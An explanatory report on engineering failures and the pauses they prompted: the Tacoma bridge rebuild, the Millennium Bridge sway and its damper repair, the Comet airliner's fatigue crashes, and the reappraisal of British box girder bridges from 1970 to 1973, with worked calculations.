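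Research explains little of the ten-year gap. WSDOT attributes most of it to the Second World War, which took the money, steel and labour, and some of it to litigation over insurance. The dates support this. The authority adopted a new design in June 1944, when it could not have obtained the steel anyway. It revised that design in 1946, and by April 1947 model tests had confirmed the final version and about a hundred companies had agreed to insure it. Contractors bid for the work later that year, but the state had no money to pay them until it completed a $14 million bond issue in March 1948. Construction then took 29 months. Without the war, the authority might have had to wait for Farquharson's results, but it could also have returned to the older practice of using a deep truss in 1941. Engineers who have since studied Eldridge's plan believe it would have survived the wind that destroyed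 Moisseiff's bridge, although nobody at the time could have explained exactly why.

Wind-tunnel testing of long bridges became routine. According to WSDOT, the US government now requires it for every bridge built with federal money, though the requirement almost certainly doesn't cover ordinary highway overpasses.

### The London footbridge

The Millennium Bridge crosses the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and the Tate Modern gallery. Its designers wanted a thin blade with little visible support, so the cables run beside the deck and sag only 2.3 metres over a central span of 144 metres. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in Ingenia by two engineers from Arup, the firm responsible for the structure, describes what happened. On 10 June 2000 up to 100,000 people crossed, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. When it was crowded, the bridge swayed from side to side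 so much that many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The swaying died down when the crowd thinned or stood still. The bridge closed on 12 June.

Two separate teams at Arup had analysed the design before construction, and another firm, Mott MacDonald, had done its own analysis. After the closure they checked everything again. Arup reported in a statement that summer, *Introducing the Millennium Bridge* (2000), that the bridge behaved as predicted apart from the sway. The design met every applicable code, but the codes did not cover this kind of movement, so checking the design against them would not have revealed it.

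Other bridges had swayed in this way. A report described a case in Germany in 1972, and a film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, moving under a crowd of demonstrators. In 1999 the new Solférino footbridge in Paris closed on its opening day because it swayed similarly, although engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat. Petroski, who had forecast a major bridge failure for around 2000, argued afterwards that the Paris and London footbridges fulfilled his forecast. Few bridge engineers knew of the earlier cases, and nobody had measured how hard walkers push sideways on a moving deck.

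Arup made that measurement a condition of the repair. It said in its statement that the most likely remedy was some form of damper, but that engineers could not choose one until they knew the force. It gave no reopening date and said only that the work would take months rather than weeks. The Millennium Bridge is one of the clearest examples of a pause to build understanding, though the pause was easier because Londoners could cross the river elsewhere.

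### How many walkers are too many

Researchers at Imperial College and Southampton University had people walk over moving surfaces in the laboratory. On the bridge, a machine shook the deck to measure its natural frequencies and damping, and from July groups of volunteers walked across. In one test, volunteers walked back and forth along the north span while organisers gradually added more people. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, then grew so violently that the organisers stopped the test. Newland, who advised the trust that funded the bridge, writes in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the span could hold about 700 people.

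The tests showed that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the deck's sideways speed and acted in the direction the deck was moving. An ordinary damper also exerts a force proportional to speed, but against the motion, so engineers call walkers negative dampers. The equation for Tacoma applies here too, with the force from the crowd replacing the force from the wind.

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, used this result to calculate how many walkers would cancel a bridge's damping completely. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the formula as

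N = 4πcfM / (μk)

N is the critical number of walkers, f is the frequency of the sway, and M is the effective moving mass. c is the damping as a fraction of the minimum that would keep a disturbed bridge from swinging. k is each walker's force per unit of deck speed, about 300 newton-seconds per metre in the tests. μ accounts for people's positions, since those near the middle of a span affect it most, and is about 0.5 for an evenly spread crowd.

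The top line of the formula is the bridge's damping force per unit of speed, and μk is the amount an average walker takes away. The energy walkers add and the energy damping removes both rise with the square of the deck's speed, so the balance between them depends on the number of walkers and not on how far the bridge is moving. This is why a bridge can seem steady until a few more people step on to it.

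The central span weighs 2 tonnes a metre, or 288 tonnes. About half of that counts as moving mass, because the ends of the span hardly move. Its slowest sideways motion has a frequency of 0.49 cycles a second, and Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) gives the measured damping as about 1 per cent. These figures produce

N = 4π × 0.01 × 0.49 × 144,000 / (0.5 × 300) ≈ 59

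At the busiest moments of opening day, there were 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre of the bridge. The central deck, about 4 metres wide, therefore held between 750 and 860 people, more than twelve times the critical number.

The formula is only approximate. For the north span, the same assumptions give a limit of about 70 walkers, but the bridge tolerated more than twice as many in the test. Rounded values for damping and walking force may explain part of the gap. Low and Burnton also report that the sway did not always begin as soon as the crowd passed the limit, and that a trigger such as a gust of wind might be needed to start it. They advise designers to assume that a trigger will occur.

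### The repair

To fix the bridge by stiffening it, engineers would have had to raise its lowest sideways frequency from 0.49 to about 1.3 cycles a second, above the range that walkers can excite. Frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, so the central span would have needed to be about nine times as stiff. The weight of the added steel would have raised that to more than ten times, and stiffening the span that much would have spoiled the thin deck.

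Arup added damping instead. It designed for two people per square metre, or about 1,150 on the central span. The formula calls for damping of nearly 20 per cent for a crowd that size, and Arup's own figure was slightly over 20. Contractors installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like car shock absorbers, most of them beneath the deck. They also fitted heavy weights on springs, tuned to absorb particular motions. Eight of these reduced sideways sway, and another 52 guarded against a similar vertical effect that Arup had never observed on the bridge.

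On 30 January 2002, about 2,000 people walked across the bridge three times at different speeds. Acceleration was typically less than one-sixth of the agreed limit, and the bridge reopened on 22 February after being closed for 20 months. ENR puts the cost of the dampers at several million dollars, and another estimate for the modifications is about $8.9 million.

### Did the walkers fall into step?

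Arup called the effect synchronous lateral excitation. On this account, a few people happen to step together and move the deck slightly. Others find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their forces combine and the sway increases. But within four days of the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson argued in a letter that marching in step had little to do with the sway. He compared the crowd to people standing up in a small boat, whose efforts to keep their balance can make the boat rock more.

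Later research has largely supported him. *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*, which models a walker as an upside-down pendulum kept upright mainly by where each foot lands, reports that some measurements on other bridges found no sign of synchronised walking when the sway began. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, examined reports from about 30 bridges and found little evidence of walkers in step. A video analysis of a crowded Japanese footbridge found that no more than a fifth of walkers were in step. In 2003 the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed at two frequencies at once, neither of which matched the crowd's average walking rate.

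Belykh and colleagues explain how unsynchronised walkers can still add energy. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the deck to the left and the other equally hard to the right. If the deck then moves left, the leg pushing left leans further and pushes harder, while the leg pushing right becomes more upright and its sideways push weakens. The forces no longer cancel, and the difference acts in the direction the deck is already moving.

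They tested the idea with three computer models, adding walkers one at a time. In the simplest, walkers could not change the timing of their steps, yet the sway still grew once enough of them were on the bridge. In the model where walkers had the strongest tendency to synchronise, they fell into step only after the sway had begun. Walking in step was therefore a result of the motion, although it could make the motion worse.

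The case still depends on how people keep their balance, which is hard to observe in a crowd. In one of the simulations, walkers who placed their feet according to their speed relative to the deck took energy out of the sway, while those who went by their speed relative to the ground added energy to it. The few laboratory experiments with virtual reality give some support to the second pattern. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* (2025) still gives the older explanation, that the London bridge swayed because walkers locked into step.

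The repair worked because Arup based it on the measured force, and enough damping will stop the sway whether that force comes from people walking in time or from people trying not to fall over. The explanation matters more for new bridges. A designer who believed that walkers must synchronise might leave out dampers on a bridge that sways only 0.4 times a second, since hardly anyone would walk slowly enough to match it. Belykh and colleagues consider this dangerous, because in their models crowds can set such a bridge moving too. In Arup's own tests in 2000, the engineers had already been surprised to find no lower limit to the frequencies that a crowd could excite.

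## The grounding of the Comet jet airliner, 1954

The Comet failed under the pressure of the air in its own cabin. Jet engines are more efficient at high altitude, so de Havilland designed the aircraft to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day. Air from the engines kept the cabin at the pressure found at 8,000 feet so that passengers would be comfortable. The pressure inside the cabin exceeded the pressure outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch, a difference about 50 percent greater than in other airliners. Each flight pressurized the cabin once and then released the pressure.

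The Comet entered passenger service on 2 May 1952, when the aircraft G-ALYP left London for Johannesburg with 36 passengers. It cruised at 460 miles an hour, over 100 miles an hour faster than any propeller airliner, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Comet's Tale*. A year later, Comets had halved the journey time from London to Tokyo to a day and a half.

De Havilland's engineers knew they were going beyond past experience. British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure and to be tested at one and a third times working pressure. The company designed the Comet's cabin to withstand two and a half times working pressure and tested it at double. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which approved British airliners, wrongly believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not wear out under normal pressure.

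### Two withdrawals

On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed either the gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls. On 10 January 1954 another Comet, G-ALYP, broke up in good weather near Elba. BOAC, de Havilland and the Board then formed a committee to list everything that might have gone wrong. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also had steel plate fitted around the turbines in case a blade flew off, which had happened in other early jet engines but had not been recorded in this type.

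The committee did consider metal fatigue, but mainly in the wing. On 20 January, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation research centre at Farnborough, showed journalists a complete Comet prototype under fatigue test, according to its *Press Visit to R.A.E* (1954). Cracks had appeared in that aircraft's wing after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. Nobody on the committee suspected the main structure of the cabin, because de Havilland's pressure tests of 1953 seemed to have ruled out fatigue there.

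The minister's safety advisers admitted that the Calcutta and Elba crashes might share an undiscovered cause, but saw no reason even to restrict Comet flights once the modifications were complete. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March.

Evidence from the sea bed was still arriving when flights resumed. De Havilland had received G-ALYP's engines only two days earlier, and the middle of the wing did not reach Farnborough until 5 April. Together they later showed that the engines had not failed and that the fire had started after the aircraft broke up. On 8 April another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples. Like G-ALYP, it had taken off from Rome and was climbing. BOAC stopped all Comet flights at once, and on 12 April the government announced that it had withdrawn the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

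The court of inquiry later blamed nobody for the March restart, because no country routinely grounded an aircraft type after one unexplained crash. But BOAC had already stopped flying the Comet in January, so it only had to wait longer. Even then, engineers might not have found the cause, since those at Farnborough turned to the cabin largely because two aircraft had broken up in similar circumstances, the second after modifications that seemed to have ruled out many other causes.

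### How pressure wears out a cabin

Engineers had studied fatigue since before the bending tests on iron bars in the 1840s. They describe a metal's resistance to fatigue with a curve that plots the size of a repeated stress against the number of cycles the metal survives. The metal survives fewer cycles at higher stresses. For steel the curve levels off at a fatigue limit, but for most aluminium alloys it keeps falling, so even a modest load will break the part if repeated often enough.

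To find the stress in a cabin's skin, imagine cutting the cabin lengthways into two halves. Over each metre of length, a pressure p pushes the halves apart with a force of 2pr, where r is the cabin's radius. The skin on either side, of thickness t, holds them together. The stress in it, called hoop stress, is therefore

σ = p × r / t

The metallurgist Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, gives the cabin's diameter as 3.2 metres and the skin's thickness as 0.71 millimetres, slightly thinner than a bank card. The working pressure was about 56,900 pascals, so

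σ = 56,900 × 1.6 / 0.00071 ≈ 128 million pascals, or 128 MPa

The alloy broke at a stress of about 450 MPa, and the stress measured in the general skin at Farnborough was only 69 MPa, so that skin had plenty of strength. The stress may have been this low because the ribs and lengthwise stiffeners carried some of the load.

This calculation does not hold near openings, because skin cannot carry tension across a hole and the load concentrates around the edges. The ratio of the highest stress to the general stress is called the stress concentration factor, and even a small round hole in a plain pressurised cylinder has a factor of 2.5. The Farnborough engineers estimated that cabin pressure alone produced a peak stress of 297 MPa near the corner of a Comet window. The skin there was 0.91 millimetres thick, for which the formula gives a hoop stress of 100 MPa, so the factor was about 3. De Havilland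 had calculated about 190 MPa, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. The company did not trust calculations to find the peak, so it relied on tests.

Withey used later crack measurements from Farnborough to work out how quickly cracks grew in Comet skin. His result has the form of a law that Paris and Erdogan proposed in 1963:

da/dN = A × (σ√(πa))⁵

Here a is the length of the crack, N the number of flights and A a constant for the alloy. Adding up the growth from a starting crack of 1.5 millimetres until the skin tears gives these points on a stress-against-cycles curve:

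| Stress on each flight (MPa) | Flights before the skin tears |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 600 |
| 128 | about 1,300 |
| 100 | about 4,400 |
| 69 | about 28,000 |

Halving the stress makes the skin last 32 times as long, so a small error in the stress causes a large error in the predicted life. Short cracks grow slowly, so about two-thirds of the skin's life passes before the crack doubles to 3 millimetres, and for most of that time an inspector would have little to see.

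### The water tank

Sir Arnold Hall, the director at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. His engineers chose G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and built a tank around it that held about 200,000 gallons of water.

The engineers filled the cabin and the tank together, so that the weight of the water inside did not strain the structure, and then pumped a little more water into the cabin to raise its pressure. Compressed air stores so much energy that a cabin full of it would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, probably destroying all trace of where the failure began. Water hardly compresses, so its pressure drops as soon as the skin splits, and engineers can usually repair the cabin and test it again. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. Each simulated two-hour flight took five minutes, and about every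 thousand flights the engineers raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, a third above normal, to check the cabin's strength.

By 24 June, less than ten weeks after Hall's decision, the cabin had burst. It had survived 1,830 simulated flights, or about 3,060 flights counting the real ones it made before the test. De Havilland had expected it to last for 10,000. The split began at the corner of a window in the forward escape hatch. It happened during one of the high-pressure checks, but the court judged that a few more ordinary flights would have had much the same effect. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, which showed that the crack had been open for several cycles before the cabin burst.

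G-ALYP and G-ALYY had broken up much earlier, after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Part of the difference came from the tank test, which left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. P. B. Walker, head of structures at Farnborough, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal 2,500 in service. He attributed the rest to scatter, the variation in life among structures built to the same drawings. At high stresses, some last at least nine times as long as others, whereas the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of little more than three.

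Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was less sure. If 3,000 flights was about average, he thought two aircraft were unlikely to both fail at around 1,000. But a single test could not show whether G-ALYU was average or unusually strong, and Tye could not suggest another cause. When a lawyer asked Walker what safe life he would give a Comet cabin based on the test, he replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all," according to *COMET INQUIRY* (1954) in the New Zealand newspaper Press.

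### The wreckage and the Cohen inquiry

The tank test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail from fatigue after a few thousand flights, but it did not show that G-ALYP's cabin had failed that way. The Royal Navy had been searching for that aircraft since January in water up to 600 feet deep, using television cameras, which nobody had used for such a search before. The engineers at Farnborough also built wooden models of the Comet that would break up where they thought the real aircraft had, and released them from a balloon. The pieces fell as the damage to the wreckage suggested the real ones had.

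They reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces well clear, so in July the search moved back along the flight path towards Rome. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two windows that covered the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. The cabin had first split beside the rear window, and the split had run forwards and backwards along the roof. Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a corner of that window. Marks on the wing showed that pieces of the cabin had hit it while the wing was still whole, so the cabin must have broken first.

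Withey studied a replica of that fracture under an electron microscope and saw what was probably a manufacturing crack about 1.5 millimetres long. Using the calculated hoop stress of 128 MPa, he predicted that the cabin would last 1,272 flights, close to the actual 1,290. The match is probably partly luck, since the table gives 28,000 flights for the lower stress measured in the general skin, and nobody had measured the stress at that bolt hole in flight. Still, the calculation shows that a crack this small could plausibly have destroyed the aircraft after so few flights.

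Lord Cohen, a judge, held the public inquiry in October and November 1954 with three technical assessors. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* recounts that Sir Lionel Heald, opening for the Crown, cited Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner.

Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who specialised in wooden propellers, offered the only rival explanation. He blamed the glue that held the stiffeners to the skin. He argued that in a fast climb the skin might become 60 or 70°C colder than the stiffeners and shrink, straining the glue until it failed. Flight tests in steady cruise found a difference of about 10°C, but Jablonsky objected that this proved little about a climb. Cohen thought the objection had some force, but he rejected the theory because the glue had a good record in other aircraft and G-ALYU's glue was sound after 3,521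 hours of flying followed by the tank test.

Cohen concluded in February 1955 that fatigue of the pressure cabin had caused the Elba crash. The Naples wreck lay more than 3,000 feet down, too deep to salvage, so he said only that the same cause was "at least possible" there. He found nobody negligent.

### Why de Havilland's test had lasted so long

In the summer of 1953, de Havilland's test section failed from fatigue at the corner of a window after about 16,000 applications of normal pressure, on top of some 2,000 earlier ones. The company had therefore seen the important fault, but only after so many applications that the result seemed reassuring.

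Before those tests, engineers had twice pressurized the same section to double its working pressure to prove its strength. Farnborough estimated that doubling the pressure would have required a stress of nearly 600 MPa at the window corners, well above what the alloy could bear. The metal there stretched permanently and passed some of its load to the surrounding skin. When the pressure was released, that skin sprang back and left the corners in compression. Normal pressure then had to overcome this compression before it could pull the corners apart, so the peak tension in each cycle was lower and fatigue took much longer to break the metal. G-ALYU had never experienced more than one and a third times its working pressure, so it had much less of this protection.

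The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats the overloading as the main reason for the misleading result. Cohen's report for the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation calls it only a partial explanation. The test section was an incomplete cabin, 26 feet long, with a stiff bulkhead closing its open end. The relevant windows were rather near the bulkhead, which may have changed the stresses around them. Scatter could also have contributed.

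Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court he had known that overloading might lengthen the section's life. He still considered the margin large enough, because no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights and the section had survived 18,000. The court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. If G-ALYY also failed from fatigue, however, its fatigue life was only one-twentieth of the test section's.

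### The square-window story

*Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, corrects the popular belief that Comets crashed because they had square passenger windows. G-ALYP's failure began at an aerial window in the roof, and G-ALYU's began at an escape hatch. Nobody ever found where G-ALYY's began. The openings also had rounded corners, so they were not truly square.

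The story has some basis. The hatch contained a cabin window, de Havilland's own test section failed at a window corner, and tight corners concentrate stress. But Cohen blamed the high stress around all the cabin's openings, which left too little margin for ordinary flaws such as those around bolt holes. Professor Murphy, a metallurgist who gave evidence, thought the most important remedy was to lower the general stress, because manufacturers could never eliminate every flaw.

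Withey puts more weight on how workers made the cabin. They punched rivets through the skin, which left small cracks around the holes. Cracks that began at the rivets around a window either ran into the opening and stopped, or grew outwards into lower stress and slowed down. Inspectors could easily spot these cracks, and a cabin with no others would have lasted more than 5,000 flights. The crack in G-ALYP's roof was more dangerous because it started about 90 millimetres from the opening and grew towards it, into higher stress, under a plate that hid it from inspectors. Making the windows rounder would not have fixed the thin skin or the punched holes.

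### From safe-life to fail-safe

In November 1954, while the court was still sitting, Heald announced that the Air Registration Board wanted at least two airframes of each new prototype for testing, one for strength and the other for fatigue. A British rule of 1956 required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. According to Japan's Failure Knowledge Database, testers must also consider the order in which loads are applied, since an early overload can change the effect of later loads. De Havilland published its findings and discussed them with organisations in Britain and abroad, so other manufacturers could use them.

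Design methods changed too. De Havilland had designed the Comet on the safe-life principle, under which engineers estimate how many flights a part can safely make, and the operator repairs or replaces it before it reaches that number. Safety therefore depends heavily on the estimate. If lives vary ninefold and the tested part happens to be a strong one, it could last 9,000 flights in the test while the same part on the weakest aircraft in service lasts only 1,000.

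In fail-safe design, engineers assume that a part will crack and arrange for other parts to carry its load. They also build in features that stop or turn a spreading crack. Boeing designed its 707 jet airliner this way, which can make an aircraft heavier and more complicated. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) credit the Comet crashes with making the industry generally aware that airframes have a limited fatigue life and that fail-safe design matters.

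But backup parts of the structure carry the load only until they crack too, so someone has to find the first crack in time. In May 1977, fatigue caused a Dan-Air 707 to lose its right tailplane as it was landing. Inspectors had also missed fatigue damage and failed glue in the joints of the Aloha Airlines 737 that lost 18 feet of its fuselage in 1988.

Engineers now combine the two approaches in what they call damage tolerance. They work out how fast a crack would grow, much as Withey did for the Comet, and schedule inspections to catch it before it becomes dangerous. Engineers still use safe life for parts that nobody can inspect, according to TU Delft's teaching text *Safety Philosophies* (2018).

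### Four years and a lost lead

The Elba and Naples crashes killed 56 people, 21 of them after the March restart. Grounding the Comet forced BOAC to close its South American routes, which cost it $280,000 a week in fares, and the airline tried to borrow propeller aircraft from Australia, according to Time's *Comet on the Bench*. Even so, BOAC's chairman told staff in July that it had made a profit of £65,000 in the first quarter of its financial year.

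De Havilland's losses are harder to add up. Strengthening the Comet 1 made it too heavy to run profitably as an airliner. The Comet 2, already in development, went only to the military, and the company built just one Comet 3. Airlines had to wait until October 1958 for the redesigned Comet 4, which had thicker skin and different windows. De Havilland built 77 of them, about twice as many as all earlier Comets together. Hawker Siddeley took over the company in 1960, when British aircraft firms were merging across the industry, so the Comet was not the only reason de Havilland lost its independence.

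The engineers at Farnborough reported the cause in September 1954, five months after the Naples crash. Most of the four-year delay went on designing, testing and building a better aircraft. Many people believe that the grounding handed the jet market to the Americans. *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, the Science Museum's catalogue entry for the piece of roof from the sea, gives a version of this view, in which the fault took four years to find and remedy and the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market by then.

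The Comet 4 also entered transatlantic service before the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8. It made the first scheduled jet crossing on 4 October 1958, and the 707 followed on 26 October. The DC-8 did not carry airline passengers until 1959. But the American manufacturers were ahead in orders. Pan American ordered 45 jets from Boeing and Douglas in October 1955, when airlines had no Comets in service. Customers had begun to lose confidence in the Comet by 1954, when Japan asked de Havilland to delay two aircraft and two Australian airlines were rumoured to be considering cancelling three more. Time magazine judged that the worst of the pressure on American manufacturers was over.

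Yet Boeing was entering the market anyway. It had begun work on its jet in 1952, before either Mediterranean crash, and by mid-1954 the prototype was about to fly. The 707 was faster than the Comet 4 and carried roughly twice as many passengers, which made it better suited to busy long routes. Without the fatigue problem, de Havilland might have had several years to sell improved Comets before the 707 arrived. It could have won many more orders, but it would probably still have lost the long-distance market to the larger American jets.

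Keeping the Comet in service would not have preserved the lead. More Comet 1s would probably have broken up as they aged, and airlines would have been unlikely to keep ordering an aircraft with that record. De Havilland's best chance of keeping the lead was to find the weakness before the crashes, by testing a complete cabin that had not already been overloaded. The Farnborough test took less than ten weeks, including building the tank.

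## British steel box girder bridges, 1970 to 1973

In 1970 two steel box girder bridges designed by the same British consulting engineers collapsed within five months of each other, one at Milford Haven in Wales and the other, the West Gate Bridge, in Melbourne. Both were still under construction, and no completed bridge of the type had ever failed. Even so, the British government set out to check every such bridge in use as well as those under construction. In June 1971 lanes were closed on 42 bridges while engineers worked out whether the design methods were sound.

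### A light box of thin plates

A box girder is a hollow beam with walls of steel plate. Stephenson's Britannia tubes were box girders with trains running inside them, but on most modern ones the traffic runs along the top. The top and bottom plates, called flanges, resist most of the bending, and the side plates, called webs, hold them apart. Upright plates called diaphragms cross the inside of the box to keep its shape. Those above the piers also pass the bridge's weight down to its supports.

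A closed box resists twisting much better than an I-shaped girder. It therefore needs fewer supports and is steadier in wind, according to a guidance note from SteelConstruction.info. Sean Brady writes in Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* that the type became popular in West Germany, which had to replace bridges destroyed in the Second World War. He adds that the collapse at Tacoma had made engineers nervous about suspension bridges. Designers could also save steel by welding ribs to thin plates instead of using thick ones, and the lighter bridge cost less to transport and support.

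Thin plates are prone to buckling. A plastic ruler squeezed from its ends bows sideways long before the plastic crushes, and a thin steel plate under compression bulges in much the same way. For a perfectly flat plate, the stress at which this begins is

σ_cr = k × π²E / (12(1 − ν²)) × (t / b)²

Here t is the plate's thickness and b its width between lines of support. E is the stiffness of steel, about 205,000 MPa, and ν, about 0.3, describes how much steel spreads sideways when squeezed. The number k depends on how the edges are supported, and is 4 for a long panel whose sides can tilt but cannot move out of the plate's plane. With these values the formula becomes roughly 741,000 × (t / b)² MPa.

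Suppose a top flange is 12 millimetres thick and 2,400 millimetres wide. Without ribs it would buckle at about 19 MPa. Mild steel can take about 250 MPa before it yields, or stretches permanently. Four lengthwise ribs divide the flange into panels 480 millimetres wide. Each panel is a fifth of the full width, so its buckling stress is 25 times higher, at about 463 MPa. By this calculation, the steel would yield before it buckled.

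Real panels are weaker, partly because they are never quite flat. Compression makes any initial bow grow by a factor of about 1 / (1 − σ/σ_cr), where σ is the applied stress and σ_cr is the buckling stress, so at half the buckling stress the bow has doubled. The steel then has to resist bending as well as compression, and part of its surface yields early. *Ultimate Load Analysis and Design of Stiffened Plates in Compression* (Chatterjee, 1978) applies the same factor to ribs that start slightly crooked.

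Welding weakens the panel further. The hot metal beside each weld shrinks as it cools, but the cold plate around it resists, so a narrow strip ends up stretched to its yield stress and squeezes the rest of the panel. Chatterjee treats a strip three times as wide as the plate is thick as typical. In the example, that means 36 millimetres along each side, or 72 in all, pulling at 250 MPa. The other 408 millimetres must balance that pull, which puts them under a compression of

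72 × 250 / 408 ≈ 44 MPa

Most of the panel has therefore used up more than a sixth of its strength before the bridge carries any load.

British designers in the 1960s often used old codes unrevised for large, slender structures, according to *Merrison Revolutionised Design after 1970 UK Box Girder Collapses* (2018). The codes had worked well for smaller girders. Dowling (1975), in *Strength of Steel Box-Girder Bridges*, explains that many of their methods did not apply directly to box girders, because these contain much wider areas of thin, ribbed plate. Fairbairn had seen thin top plates buckle in 1845, but designers in the 1960s had much less experience with thin plates than with the thicker girders the codes were written for.

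### Milford Haven and West Gate

The first sign of trouble came in November 1969, when a new bridge over the Danube in Vienna buckled in three places as it cooled that evening, hours after workers had joined its two halves. At Milford Haven on 2 June 1970, workers were building a span outwards from a pier with no support under its far end. The span had extended 61 metres over the River Cleddau when it buckled above the pier and fell, killing four people.

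The diaphragm at the pier carried all the weight of the overhanging steel, and it buckled. Brady writes that designers did not then know how complicated the stresses in such plates are, and that the codes reflected this. According to an account on Structurae, an engineering database, the diaphragm was only half its designed thickness, which would put some of the blame on whoever made or fitted it. But *Contractual lessons from construction failures* (Charrett, 2009) reports that the official inquiry blamed the design.

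The consultants, Freeman, Fox & Partners, called the Milford Haven collapse a once-in-a-lifetime event and pointed out that West Gate's builders were using a different method. The bridge's owner asked for an independent check of the design, but the consultants gave the job to an associated firm. In September that firm warned that some joints were likely to be overstressed. The consultants also found weak places and recommended adding 160 tons of steel. Construction continued in the meantime, and the firm's final report arrived after West Gate had collapsed.

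At West Gate, builders made each 112-metre span as two lengthwise halves, lifted them separately and then joined them. On the west side, one half sat about 115 millimetres higher than the other, so workers loaded the higher half with concrete blocks to push it down. Brady gives the weight of the blocks as 51 tonnes, while *Remembering the West Gate Bridge collapse 50 years on* (Monash Lens, 2020) gives 80. The halves came level, but the top flange buckled right across.

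The span stood like this for a month. On 15 October workers began removing bolts from a joint in the flange so that its plates could slide flat. This had worked on the east side, where the buckle was smaller and there were no blocks. But each bolt they removed increased the stress in the rest of the flange. After they had removed about 37 bolts, the others sheared, the span fell 50 metres, and 35 people died.

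The Australian Royal Commission called the deaths "utterly unnecessary" and said that no new or untested material had failed unexpectedly, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Disaster At West Gate*. It found errors of arithmetic and engineering principle that nobody had caught, and safety margins too low for many stages of construction even without the blocks. Brady instead blames a general failure to understand thin plates. The evidence supports both explanations. Better theory would have helped most at Milford Haven, where the codes gave little guidance on the part that failed. At West Gate, a competent check using existing knowledge would have found many of the mistakes.

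### From new bridges to bridges in use

Three weeks after West Gate fell, the environment secretary, Peter Walker, announced a technical committee. According to Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, the committee was to decide whether the two collapses called for a rethink of major box girder bridges about to be built in the United Kingdom, examine the design rules, draft interim guidance and recommend research. Its terms of reference did not mention bridges already carrying traffic. Alec Merrison, a physicist and vice-chancellor of the University of Bristol, chaired the committee. The other members were two consulting engineers, a professor of civil engineering and a director of a large steel fabricator.

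By the summer of 1971 the committee had drafted rules for appraising existing designs. Engineers had to check each panel of plate between ribs, and then each ribbed panel between cross-frames, allowing for uneven plates and welding stresses. They checked for collapse and for unserviceability, which the committee defined as yielding over a small area.

Officials realised that some bridges in use might not meet the draft rules. Walker acted before the committee's interim report reached him on 2 July. In June, Commercial Motor's news item *Bridge reappraisals* reported that one lane would close on each carriageway of the 42 bridges and that the checks would take "some weeks". In July, Hansard (1971) recorded delays to 61 bridges under construction and checks on another 23 in England still at the design or tender stage.

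In this report's terms, the lane closures were a restriction and the delays to unfinished bridges were a pause. Walker could impose both on trunk roads, for which he was responsible. He could only advise local authorities to do the same on their own roads, much as the Railway Commissioners had written to the railway companies in 1847.

He described the risk to bridges in use as "very slight", and some members of Parliament thought he was overreacting. In January 1972 one of them pointed out that no box girder bridge had ever failed once it was in place, and asked whether the department was being overcautious. Graham Page, a minister in the department, agreed that none had but still wanted every bridge examined, according to Hansard's *Box Girder Bridges Birkenhead* (1972).

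The objection had some force, because parts of a bridge may carry more load during construction than they ever do afterwards, and the finished bridges had all survived that stage. But years of safe use showed little about whether a bridge could carry the heaviest load it was designed for, such as lorries standing nose to tail in every lane, because ordinary traffic rarely comes close to that load. Closing a lane in each direction reduced the maximum possible load while engineers did the calculations.

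### What the checks found

The checks took far longer than a few weeks. In December 1971, according to Hansard, England had 51 box girder bridges in use. The department had freed 19 of them from restrictions and was arranging to strengthen 8, and engineers were still appraising the other 24. By the end of March 1972, the department had freed 26 bridges, while 9 were being strengthened or about to be and 16 had not been fully appraised (Hansard, 1972). Twenty of the 26 had met the rules as built, and the other 6 had needed extra steel.

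Engineers had left the larger and more complicated bridges until last, and these did much worse. Charrett's final figures show that 32 of the 51 bridges needed strengthening, so practically all of the last 16 must have failed the check. Twenty-eight of 37 bridges not yet open also failed. In December 1972, 56 of 75 bridges in use were fully open and 19 were still restricted until they could be strengthened (Hansard, 1972).

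The repairs ranged widely in size. A minister said in January that workers had added steel weighing up to 61.5 per cent of a bridge's original weight, according to Hansard (1972). Charrett gives a range from almost nothing to 12.5 per cent, with two exceptional cases, and the 61.5 per cent figure was probably one of those. Small bridges cost little to repair. Estimates published in December 1971 included £5,000 for a bridge in Lancashire and £50,000 for work on the M5 near Birmingham. Strengthening the box girders of the Severn Bridge, a long suspension bridge, cost £538,500 and took until 1976, according to Hansard (1977).

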